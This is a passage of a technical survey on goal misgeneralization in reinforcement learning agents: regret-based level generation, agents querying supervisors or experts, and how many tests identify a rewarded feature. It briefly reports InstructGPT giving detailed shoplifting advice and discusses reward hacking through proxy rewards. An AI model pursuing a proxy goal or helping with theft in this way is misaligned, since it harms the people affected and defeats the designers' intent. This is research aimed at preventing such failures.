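The necessary share depends partly on what the learner finds easy to detect. In the dish experiment, the agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which encouraged the agent to follow the dish. When the input included each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A learner whose preferences already favor the intended goal therefore seems to need less variation. In this respect, the third and fourth views support each other.

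Regret-based training took about twice as long per run, around 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese mazes, because the program has to play extra episodes to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether domain randomization could match it with more training. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps, as one would expect if longer training reduces ε. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

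In another experiment, the unusual levels had cheese only in a square region around the corner, much as in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every size of this region when cheese could be anywhere in the test. The regret-based methods increased the share of the unusual levels in training, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese throughout the maze.

### Where the adversary failed

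Every method except ACCEL with exact regret needed a minimum share of distinguishing levels to work. PLR can replay only levels that the generator has produced, so at α = 0, where the generator produces no distinguishing levels, it has none to replay. The main version of ACCEL had the same limit.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested ACCEL with other kinds of edits. When each edited level reverted to an ordinary one with probability 1 − α, ACCEL lost much of its ability to multiply useful levels and did worse. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, where the generator always put the cheese in the corner.

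The failure with keys and chests came from inaccurate estimates of regret. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent seldom achieves a high return by chance. The highest return so far is then well below the best possible one, and the program underestimates how badly the agent is doing. ACCEL made this worse by copying levels that only appeared to have high regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. More advanced methods and larger values of α reduced the number of positions where agents failed to reach the cheese, but even some agents with good average scores still failed at particular positions.

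Researchers are still working on how to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the theoretical guarantee that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent can solve every solvable level once it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice. An adversary with poor estimates may never reach that equilibrium. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments, and instead selects levels by *learnability*, which is high when the agent solves a level some of the time but has not mastered it. This score might overlook the levels that matter here. An agent that always runs past the coin never solves a level with the coin elsewhere, so that level scores as low as an impossible one. Abdel Sadek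 and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

### Adding variation late

Designers may notice a false correlation only after training an agent, and then add new levels and train it further. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that old goals can survive this. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, then trained copies for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. They then gave each of the 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Agents were still drawn to features of the first object even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the first and second training objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would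 have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal raises the weights of its features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4, all weights start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. When training switches to a black cross, "cross" already contributes 2, so "black" and "cross" gain only 1 each. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4. The model predicts it will choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only black crosses.

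The experiment is only indirect evidence about late variation. During training, these agents never had to choose between the old goal and the new one, as they would in levels designed to separate them. Each agent also had only one random seed, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well. The experiment is still a reason to vary the environment from the start, as Langosco and colleagues did with their 2% of levels.

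### Whether designers can build the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, but not that the designers know the proxy or which levels would expose it. This is an advantage over checking a list of suspected proxies, because high regret can reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. They add that simulators and programs that generate environments already allow training in a very wide range of situations, and they expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or creating levels with high regret.

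Language models have begun to do some of this work. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own training environment after each stage of reinforcement learning. It receives summaries of its training behavior, its failures on validation problems and statistics about the environment, then proposes new settings for the environment generator. In the test task, several agents on a grid must reach their own goals without colliding or stepping into holes. According to the paper, people still do most of the work of improving training environments by hand.

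These replies help only if the set of possible levels is broad enough. ACCEL could move the cheese at α = 0 because programmers had written an edit that moves cheese. When the edits changed only the walls and the mouse's starting point, there were no useful levels for it to find. A language model that learns from validation failures has a similar limit, because an agent that runs to the end does not fail if the coin is at the end of every validation level too.

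Shah and colleagues say that anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation is a core difficulty. They describe an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Few designers would think to vary whether a ruler appears. Some features of the world also stay fixed for years. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI assistant learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, and always books restaurants because the user has liked them so far. During the pandemic, it keeps booking restaurants although the user would prefer a video call.

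Designers can partly check for such gaps by testing the agent on requirements they left out of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many of these they need to estimate how much worse the agent does on requirements in general than on those in its training. They measure this difference on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold. Their simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 test examples to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the designers must draw the requirements at random from everything they care about, and both training and the test will miss any requirement that nobody could formulate. When no informative level is available, the agent can instead ask an expert what to do, as in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024).

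### Whether the reward is right in the new levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in CoinRun, because the program can check whether the character has touched the coin, wherever it is. In other tasks, the reward may itself be a shortcut that works only in familiar situations. Suppose the programmers of the nine-square room had written code that rewarded the agent for entering the top right square. Nobody would notice the mistake as long as the coin was always there. Once they moved the coin, this reward would train the agent to ignore it. A regret-based adversary would make the problem worse, because an agent that went for the coin would have high regret under this code, and the adversary would keep choosing levels where the coin had moved until the agent stopped going for it.

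Shah and colleagues discuss a possible case of this in InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model trained on human judgments to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked about stealing from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. They suspect that most of its training questions were harmless, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. If so, more harmful questions in training would have separated the two goals. But the people judging the answers were told to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they judged such answers inconsistently. Adding harmful questions would then have helped only if the judges had also been given clearer instructions.

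One reply is to allow for errors in the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behavior there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their work and proposes, for future research, minimizing the worst-case regret over a range of possible correlations between a proxy reward and the true one. This would protect against a misjudged correlation within the range, but somebody would still have to choose the range.

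Another reply is to use the new levels without their rewards. The standard agent in *CoinRun*, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where it was placed randomly, perhaps often just by running into it. A second agent kept learning in levels with randomly placed coins but without reward information, and the paper reports that it generalized the goal correctly. Seeing the coin away from the end can show an agent that "get the coin" and "go to the right" are different goals. But without rewards in these levels, the agent's choice between the two has to come from an assumption built into its learning method.

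New levels can also require designers to decide what they want the agent to pursue. Training Langosco and colleagues' line-seeking agent on mazes with both a yellow gem and a red line would separate color from shape, but the designers would first have to choose which object to reward.

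## The case for letting the learner ask

The fifth view is that learners should ask questions, called *queries*, to get the evidence that exploration cannot supply. Suppose the agent in the nine-square room could ask what reward it would get for stepping onto the coin if the coin lay at the bottom right. The agent could never create this situation by playing, but someone who knows the reward rule could answer at once. A supervisor can judge a level from a description, so designers would not have to build a new level with the coin moved.

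The earlier proof does not rule out learning by asking, because it covers only histories of states, actions and rewards. A supervisor's answer adds a new factor, P(answer | question, R), to the probability of the learner's data. The learner chooses its question from its past, so the probability of that choice cancels out of the odds between two reward functions, as the probabilities of its actions do. The new factor does not cancel if the answer is more likely under one reward function than the other.

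A learner can make four kinds of request. It can ask for a reward label for a step, whether recorded or imagined, or ask the supervisor to compare two outcomes. It can also ask an expert to show what to do, with a single action or a whole demonstration. Once people are using the agent, it can ask for help, and an expert then acts in its place for a while. With the coin at the bottom right of the room, each request could separate the two goals:

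| Request | Example | Answer under "coin" | Answer under "corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward label | A step onto the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison | Walking to the coin or to the empty corner | The coin is better | The corner is better |
| Expert's action | The next move from the bottom middle square | Right | Up |
| Help in use | The expert takes over at the start | Walks to the coin | Walks to the corner, avoiding the coin |

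If the learner starts out treating the two goals as equally likely, a correct reward label for the moved coin gives it one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Asking about a step onto the coin in its usual corner gives it no information, because the answer is 1 under either goal.

How much the agent learns also depends on which square it asks about. If it asks for the expert's move from the starting square instead of the bottom middle one, the answer "right" leaves both goals possible. An expert who wants the coin always goes right, but an expert who wants the corner has five shortest paths that avoid the coin, and two of them also start by going right. If that expert picks among the five at random, the answer "right" multiplies the odds in favor of "coin" by only 2.5.

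### Questions about imagined situations

A learner can ask about a moved coin only if it has some way to describe one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a learner that generates the situations it asks about. They illustrate the need for this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it toward one person. Someone who minimizes deaths and someone who refuses to cause any harm would agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. Labels for these common situations therefore don't show which principle the supervisor holds. A single label is enough to tell if it covers the rare situation where both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

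The method, called ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on data from random behavior. Several neural networks then learn to classify each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the classes determine the predicted reward. To choose a question, the program searches for an imagined path τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how useful the supervisor's labels would be, p(τ) is the path's probability under the model, and λ determines how realistic the path has to be. The program uses four versions of J in turn. They favor paths on which the networks disagree, paths with high predicted reward, paths with low predicted reward, and paths unlike any that the supervisor has already labeled. After each round of labels, the networks train again.

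This formula can fail in the nine-square room. A perfectly accurate model of the training levels would give a coin at the bottom right a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any λ above zero would exclude the only useful question.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal at the lower left and a trap at the upper right. In training, the agent started near the goal and seldom came close to the trap. In the test, it started near the trap. They compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about states the agent had visited, one following its current reward model and the other moving at random. Neither ever succeeded in the test. They had not learned to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without visiting one after the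 initial data collection, and its agent stayed out of the trap. This required a low λ, but in a car-racing game where training and testing situations were similar, the most realistic questions worked best.

The supervisor in these experiments was a program that answered every question using the true reward function, so its answers were correct even for odd situations. The learner also had help in imagining new cases. In the navigation task, a state was a pair of coordinates, which could describe any place on the map. In another task, the learner had labels only for handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and was tested on 0 to 4, but its image generator had trained on all ten digits.

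A later paper, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), replaced the program with people. They spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional world safely to provide data for the model, and 10 hours judging rewards. The resulting agent learned to collect objects with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents during training than a conventional reinforcement learning agent.

A learner can also ask a person to compare paths in imagined situations. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that keeps a probability distribution over the weights a person might give to features such as route length or ground type. The robot samples several sets of weights from this distribution and finds the best path for each. It then shows the person the pair of paths whose comparison it expects to be most informative. An outer search varies the environment, for example by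 moving objects on a table or turning grass into gravel, to find one where the sampled weights lead to clearly different paths. In the nine-square room, this search would vary the coin's position. The robot only has to draw the changed environment, whereas the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied need levels in which an agent can train.

In simulations of three tasks, Tung and colleagues' robot learned rewards that correlated with the true rewards at 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. A method restricted to the current environment leveled off at around 0.6 and stopped producing informative questions after about eight comparisons. In a separate study, 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. The median correlation in a tabletop task was 0.97, compared with 0.51 for the restricted method. The instructions told participants what to prefer, so the study tested whether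 people could convey a known preference. The robot also started with a list of the relevant features and only had to learn their weights.

### Learning several explanations at once

A learner with only one explanation for its rewards has no reason to ask which explanation is right. Training several networks does not necessarily help, since they may all adopt the same easy explanation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that forces a learner to find different explanations. In the paper's introductory example, every training picture of a cow has grass in the background and every picture of a camel has sand, so a classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background.

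DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to classify the training pictures correctly. The learner also receives unlabeled pictures from the setting where people will use it, some of which show unusual combinations, such as a cow in the desert. Training pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled pictures toward statistical independence. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every picture by reversing the other's answers while still using the same feature. The learner then requests labels for the pictures on which its heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

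They tested this on pictures of birds, with training data that showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Accuracy here is for whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The same, using labels to pick the better network | 36.0% |
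| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels barely helped the ordinary networks, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background, so picking the better one changed little. Four labels for new pictures helped DivDis more than 128 labels helped two methods that used them for further training.

In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. One new label was enough to choose the better of two heads, but Lee and colleagues also found a way to choose without one. They visualized which part of a training image mattered to each head and found that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle determines the class can pick the right head from this single familiar image. A supervisor's comment on the learner's reason for an answer can therefore be informative even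 in a familiar case, where a reward label would not be.

*CoinRun*, by Armstrong and colleagues, applies a similar idea to goal misgeneralization. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. The ACE algorithm compared these with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to "go to the right" and "get the coin". The agent could then show a person one typical image for each candidate and ask which was correct. The person's choice provides one bit of information. After that choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

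The researchers tested four policies on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with and without jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent that knows which candidate is correct | 71.70% |

The agent that knew the correct candidate sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, where the standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall and kept jumping. The agent that pursued both goals did fairly well without an answer, but pursuing both is not always possible. In the nine-square room, touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent could not collect a coin at the bottom right and then go to the corner.

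The one bit was so valuable only because the designers had already supplied levels in which the coin was away from the right-hand end. These levels helped ACE form both candidates, and the agent later practiced in levels of the same kind. ACE is also proprietary, so others can't easily examine why it produced these two candidates out of the many that fit the training rewards.

### Questions about recorded situations

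Many learners can ask only about situations they have already recorded. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent looks back over each episode and asks people about the states and actions it was least certain of. This saves people's time, but in the nine-square room every question would be about a situation where the coin is in the corner.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) let the learner ask about any state in a fixed collection of recorded steps, including states its own policy might never reach. The learner gets a limited number of labels, so it has to choose which states to ask about. The researchers found that the most valuable labels either guide the agent along the best paths or help it recover after leaving them.

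Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, analyze how much such labels can achieve. Their learner fits a reward model to the labeled steps, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and then learns a policy from all the records. Let J be a policy's expected return. They prove, for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, that with high probability

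J(best policy) − J(learned policy) ≤ Γ(D) + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √E[σ²].

Labels cannot change Γ(D), which depends on the recorded steps D. The second term has a factor α, which sets how cautious the estimate is, and depends on σ, the reward model's uncertainty about a step, averaged over the steps that the best policy would take. Labels should therefore reduce uncertainty about those steps. Since the learner does not know the best policy, Zhang and colleagues' method looks for uncertain steps that can lead to states that currently seem valuable.

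Their measure of uncertainty also shows why asking about familiar steps helps so little in the room. For a step described by a list of numbers φ, σ² = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all labeled steps, and λ keeps the model from fitting a few labels too closely. Suppose φ has two entries, one for touching the coin and one for entering the corner. Each is 1/√2 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and λ = 1. The squared uncertainty about a coin outside the corner is then 0.5 before any labels. Labels for coins in the corner reduce it toward 0.25 but never below, however many the supervisor provides, because they determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Ten labels for a coin outside the corner would then reduce it to about 0.07, but the learner can request them only if the records contain such a coin.

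A learner can also choose among recorded steps that already have rewards, without asking anyone. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) had learners train more often on steps where their predictions were uncertain or wrong. For a version of the corner maze, they recorded 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal at a random location. Active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half as many training steps, though both ended with similar rewards.

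In a traffic simulation, a tile lit up whenever the vehicle ahead had stopped. Obeying the tile instead of the traffic light was correct in 98% of the data. With uniform sampling, the tile made training take four times as long, but active sampling almost eliminated this delay. In the racing game Enduro, where the screen showed the agent's previous action as a misleading clue, active sampling raised the best score by about 40%. It did better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it.

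Active sampling helped here for the same reason it helps with other neglected experiences. The records already contained cases that separated the true cause from the false clue, and active sampling made the learner practice them more. Without the 200 unusual maze episodes, "top-right corner" and "goal" would both predict every recorded reward without error, so both would have a total error of zero however the episodes were weighted. Resampling only changes how often the learner uses existing cases, while a query about an imagined maze can add a new one.

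### Asking an expert what to do

Experts can show what to do even when they would find it hard to score the outcome. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares asking an expert with trying out the candidate policies. The learner imitates recordings of an expert without receiving rewards. In the paper's example, a car learns from video that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The learner can reproduce the recordings by braking when the light is on, but this rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

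With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes for the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the expert under any of these sets, by hiding the features that a given set leaves out. They then narrowed down the sets in two ways. In one, the learner ran a mixture of the candidate policies and asked the expert for the right action in the states where the policies disagreed most. In the other, it ran the candidates one at a time and compared their total rewards.

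Both methods found the correct causes in two simple control tasks. The expert-query method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly requests the expert's action in states the learner has reached. To get similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of questions in one task and tens of thousands in the other. However, running the policies led to better final rewards, and the expert queries did not work in three Atari games. The researchers attribute this to agreement with an expert being an imperfect substitute for reward. A policy may match the expert's action in most states and still make the few mistakes that lose a game.

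The Atari agents saw their previous action on the screen as a misleading clue. Running the candidate policies for 1,000 episodes restored much of the lost performance:

| Game | Score without the clue | Score with the clue | Score after running the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.3 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 36.7 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 54.5 | 24.0 | 66.3 |

Acting could work here because the false clue fails as soon as the learner takes control, so this is weak evidence that acting is better than asking in general. A car that waits for the brake light before braking never brakes, and it soon collects a bad score. In the nine-square room, however, a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the corner both have a return of 0.73 in every training episode, so running them would not show which is right.

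The methods also depend on having separate features to hide. The final version of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* includes a test in which the researchers mixed the features with a fixed rotation. After 20 expert queries, the score in one control task was −165 with mixed features, compared with −140 with unmixed features.

Such confusion is still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists examples in driving and robotics, and describes querying the expert during operation as the general but expensive remedy. Each of the other remedies suits one kind of false clue, and nobody has shown that it works for other kinds.

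A learner that chooses where demonstrations start can need fewer of them. The learner in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates how much it expects to learn about the reward from each possible starting state, and the expert then demonstrates from the one with the highest value. In the nine-square room, choosing the starting state would help only if at least one of the options had the coin outside the corner.

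A robot can also tell the expert what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. If the cup passes a laptop at very different distances in the demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or they may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When a scene contains irrelevant objects, a language model first removes the features that people are unlikely to care about.

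In a study with 12 people, the robot's learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the range of true rewards across all test paths. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned so far before asking. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance.

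Merker and colleagues' signal could be misleading for features that never vary separately. Every good demonstration in the nine-square room ends at distance zero from both the coin and the corner. Because neither distance varies, the robot would conclude that the person had attended carefully to both and would not ask about either.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent would detect by itself that it needed help. They trained the agent with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then ran it in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the agent asked for help, an expert, which was a second agent trained with random coin positions, chose its next action.

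The researchers first used five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action, such as whether the probability of its preferred action was unusually low. They set the threshold for "unusual" from the training levels, so they could control how often the agent asked. With each of the five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely.

But the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. Its uncertainty was about which button to press, and on its way to the wall it could be confident about that while pursuing the wrong goal. Its habits stopped giving it a clear next move only at the wall, when the level didn't end.

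Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual observations. One version examined the screen image, and the other examined the agent's internal representation of it, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. Both did better than the measures of action uncertainty, though the screen-image version did so only slightly. An agent that asked for help at random moments clearly outperformed all five of those measures, and neither version of the detector beat it. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

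To find out how well an agent could do, the researchers trained two further programs in the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. These were not practical solutions, because designers normally cannot train in the situations they failed to foresee. One program received the screen image and the other received the agent's internal representation. Both collected far more coins than any of the earlier methods, but they asked in different situations:

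| Input to the program | Share of time it asked with a coin present | Share of time it asked without a coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The program with the screen image requested help when a coin appeared. The other tended to request help near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. This was a good strategy because many coins lay on ledges, and the expert could then take the agent to the right landing place. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin, which would explain why the coin did not trigger requests based on the agent's own uncertainty.

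The inference is plausible but indirect. A program that finds a good strategy without using the coin gains little by extracting faint information about it, so the coin might still be represented in a form that is hard to use. But the result fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimates. Training did not reward either agent for distinguishing the coin from its usual surroundings.

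The experiment also shows that help can improve behavior without correcting the goal. The expert's actions led the agent to more coins, but the researchers did not retrain the agent on them, so it would have gone back to running past coins without the expert. Some of the same researchers later released a benchmark for this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). Its agents train without interacting with an expert, then must decide during the test when to act alone and when to hand over control.

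### Three conditions for a useful question

A query can settle whether reward comes from the coin or the corner only if the learner is considering both hypotheses, the answer would differ between them, and the supervisor can determine that answer.

*Holding both hypotheses* requires more than being able to represent the coin. A learner with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of "corner" expects to gain only about 0.08 bits by asking about a moved coin, compared with one bit at even odds. If it asks only when it expects to learn a lot, it may never ask, even though the answer could show that it had been wrong all along. A learner might ask the right question without suspecting anything, as when ReQueST generates paths because they are new, but it would still have to connect the answer to the coin. If its network treats all positions of the coin alike, a label of 0 for an empty corner will look like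 noise.

Separating the hypotheses depends on which situations the learner can describe. If the features occur separately anywhere in the agent's records, those records are enough. Otherwise, someone has to provide unlabeled examples where they do, or the learner needs a model that can generate combinations it has not observed. A model that reproduces its training data too closely will not generate them. Prior knowledge can help here even when it does not settle which goal is right. For example, a language model could use the fact that coins can lie anywhere to propose a level with the coin in the middle, and a person could then judge which goal is right.

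Asking helps only if the supervisor can tell the answer. If a supervisor gives the wrong label 10% of the time, one answer multiplies the odds in favor of the label given by 9 and provides about 0.53 bits on average, while at a 50% error rate it provides nothing. Comparisons can be noisier. Under the model of human choice that Tung and colleagues use, a person comparing outcomes worth 1 and 0 picks the better one only 73% of the time, so one answer multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Repeating the question helps if the mistakes are independent, but not if the supervisor consistently misunderstands it.

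The most informative situation for the learner may also be the hardest for a person to judge. Reddy and colleagues warn that when λ is zero, their program can produce paths nobody can interpret. The people in Tung and colleagues' study also found it harder to compare randomly generated paths than paths that each served a clear preference.

Sometimes a supervisor understands the question and still has no answer. This could happen to the designers of the yellow-line maze if the agent asked whether to seek a yellow gem or a red line.

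## Which interventions identify the rewarded feature, and how many are needed

A designer who moves the coin, an agent with a magic wand and a supervisor who judges an imagined level all provide situations in which features that used to occur together occur separately. The five views differ mainly on who should provide these situations, but they have to meet the same requirements in every case.

More variation does not help if the features still move together. CoinRun's two million levels varied in length, but the coin was always at the end.

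Designers can also fail to separate features that they think of as one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel of the image. Suppose designers want an agent to seek yellow things, so they add mazes where the goal is a yellow gem instead of a line. The gems are visible in both channels, so an agent that looks only for green will still find every one of them.

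A test separates two features if exactly one of them is present. A set of tests is guaranteed to identify the rewarded feature only if it separates every pair of candidates. Mathematicians call such a set a *separating system*, and Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) use results about these systems to choose scientific experiments.

### Counting the tests

Suppose k features have always come with reward, exactly one of them causes it, and someone can show the learner any subset of them without the rest. Each test shows whether one subset brings reward, so m tests can give at most 2^m patterns of results. The learner can tell the features apart only if each one gives a different pattern, so it needs at least log₂ k tests, rounded up to a whole number.

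That number is also enough. Number the features from 0 to k − 1 and write the numbers in binary. The first test shows every feature whose first digit is 1, the second shows every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. The answers then spell out the number of the rewarded feature. Eight features take three tests:

| Test | Features shown | Answer if feature 5 (binary 101) brings the reward |
|---|---|---|
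| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Reward |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | No reward |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Reward |

Showing one feature at a time would take up to seven tests, and 4.4 on average. The first test provides only about 0.54 bits of information, compared with one bit for a test that shows half the features. Choosing each test based on earlier answers still takes three tests in the worst case, because no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

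Random tests work almost as well. Suppose each test includes each feature independently with probability 1/2. A test fails to rule out a wrong candidate if that candidate and the rewarded feature are both present or both absent, which happens half the time. A wrong candidate therefore remains after m tests with probability 1/2^m, and the average number remaining is (k − 1)/2^m. With eight features, that is 0.875 after three tests and about 0.007 after ten. With 1,000 features, 17 random tests leave fewer than 0.01 wrong candidates on average, while the binary scheme takes ten tests.

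Random tests work well only if the features vary independently. If two features appear separately in a fraction ε of levels, the probability that m random levels fail to rule out the wrong one is (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.02, the fraction that was enough in Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment, this probability falls below 1% after 228 levels. If the features never appear separately (ε = 0), it stays at 100%. These figures cover only what can be inferred from the data, not how soon training changes the agent's behavior.

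The count also depends on the assumption that a single feature brings the reward. Reward might instead require a set of features, such as being both yellow and a line. There are 2^k possible sets, so the learner needs at least k tests. Exactly k are enough if it leaves out one feature at a time and checks whether the reward stops.

If reward may depend on any combination of the k features, testing one subset doesn't show whether another is rewarded. Two rules can agree on every subset except the last one tested, so the learner has to try all 2^k subsets.

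| Assumption about the reward | Tests for 8 features | Tests for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one feature brings it | 3 | 5 |
| It requires every feature in some unknown set | 8 | 20 |
| It is a sum of a constant, an amount for each feature and an amount for each pair | 37 | 211 |
| It may depend on any combination | 256 | 1,048,576 |

In the third row, the number of tests equals the number of unknown amounts, since each test gives one equation. Assuming a form for the reward can therefore save far more tests than choosing subsets cleverly, so prior knowledge can help even when it isn't enough to identify which feature matters.

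Designers usually need fewer tests than a learner, because they already know which feature they reward and only have to rule out the others. If exactly one feature brings the reward, one level with the coin and none of the other candidates is enough, however many there are. If the reward might require a set of features, a second level with everything except the coin shows that the coin is necessary. Knowing the rewarded feature doesn't help if any combination of features might matter, because an untested combination could be an exception.

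### Experiments on whole causal graphs

Scientists often face a harder problem, in which any variable might cause any other. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among N variables. In each experiment, researchers randomize some of the variables and observe the rest, collecting as much data as they need.

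If an experiment randomizes only the first of two variables and the second changes along with it, the first influences the second. If the second doesn't change, either the two aren't linked or the second influences the first. An experiment that randomizes neither variable can show whether they are linked. Randomizing both gives no information about a link, because it removes any influence one had on the other. In the worst case, each pair therefore needs two informative experiments.

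If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough and may all be necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. If experiments can randomize any number of variables independently, log₂ N + 1 are enough. The method is to randomize half the variables, then half of each half, and so on, and to add one experiment that randomizes nothing. If an experiment can randomize at most c variables, with c less than N/2, the number is

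(N/c − 1) + (N/2c) log₂ c.

For 64 variables, this gives 63 experiments if each one intervenes on a single variable, 19 if each can intervene on up to eight, and seven if there is no limit.

Finding the rewarded feature is easier because the reward at a step cannot cause the features that led to it. Any link must therefore run from a feature to the reward, so nobody has to randomize the reward. A single experiment can test every feature against the reward by randomizing all the features independently. The counts for random subsets give the number of levels this experiment needs.

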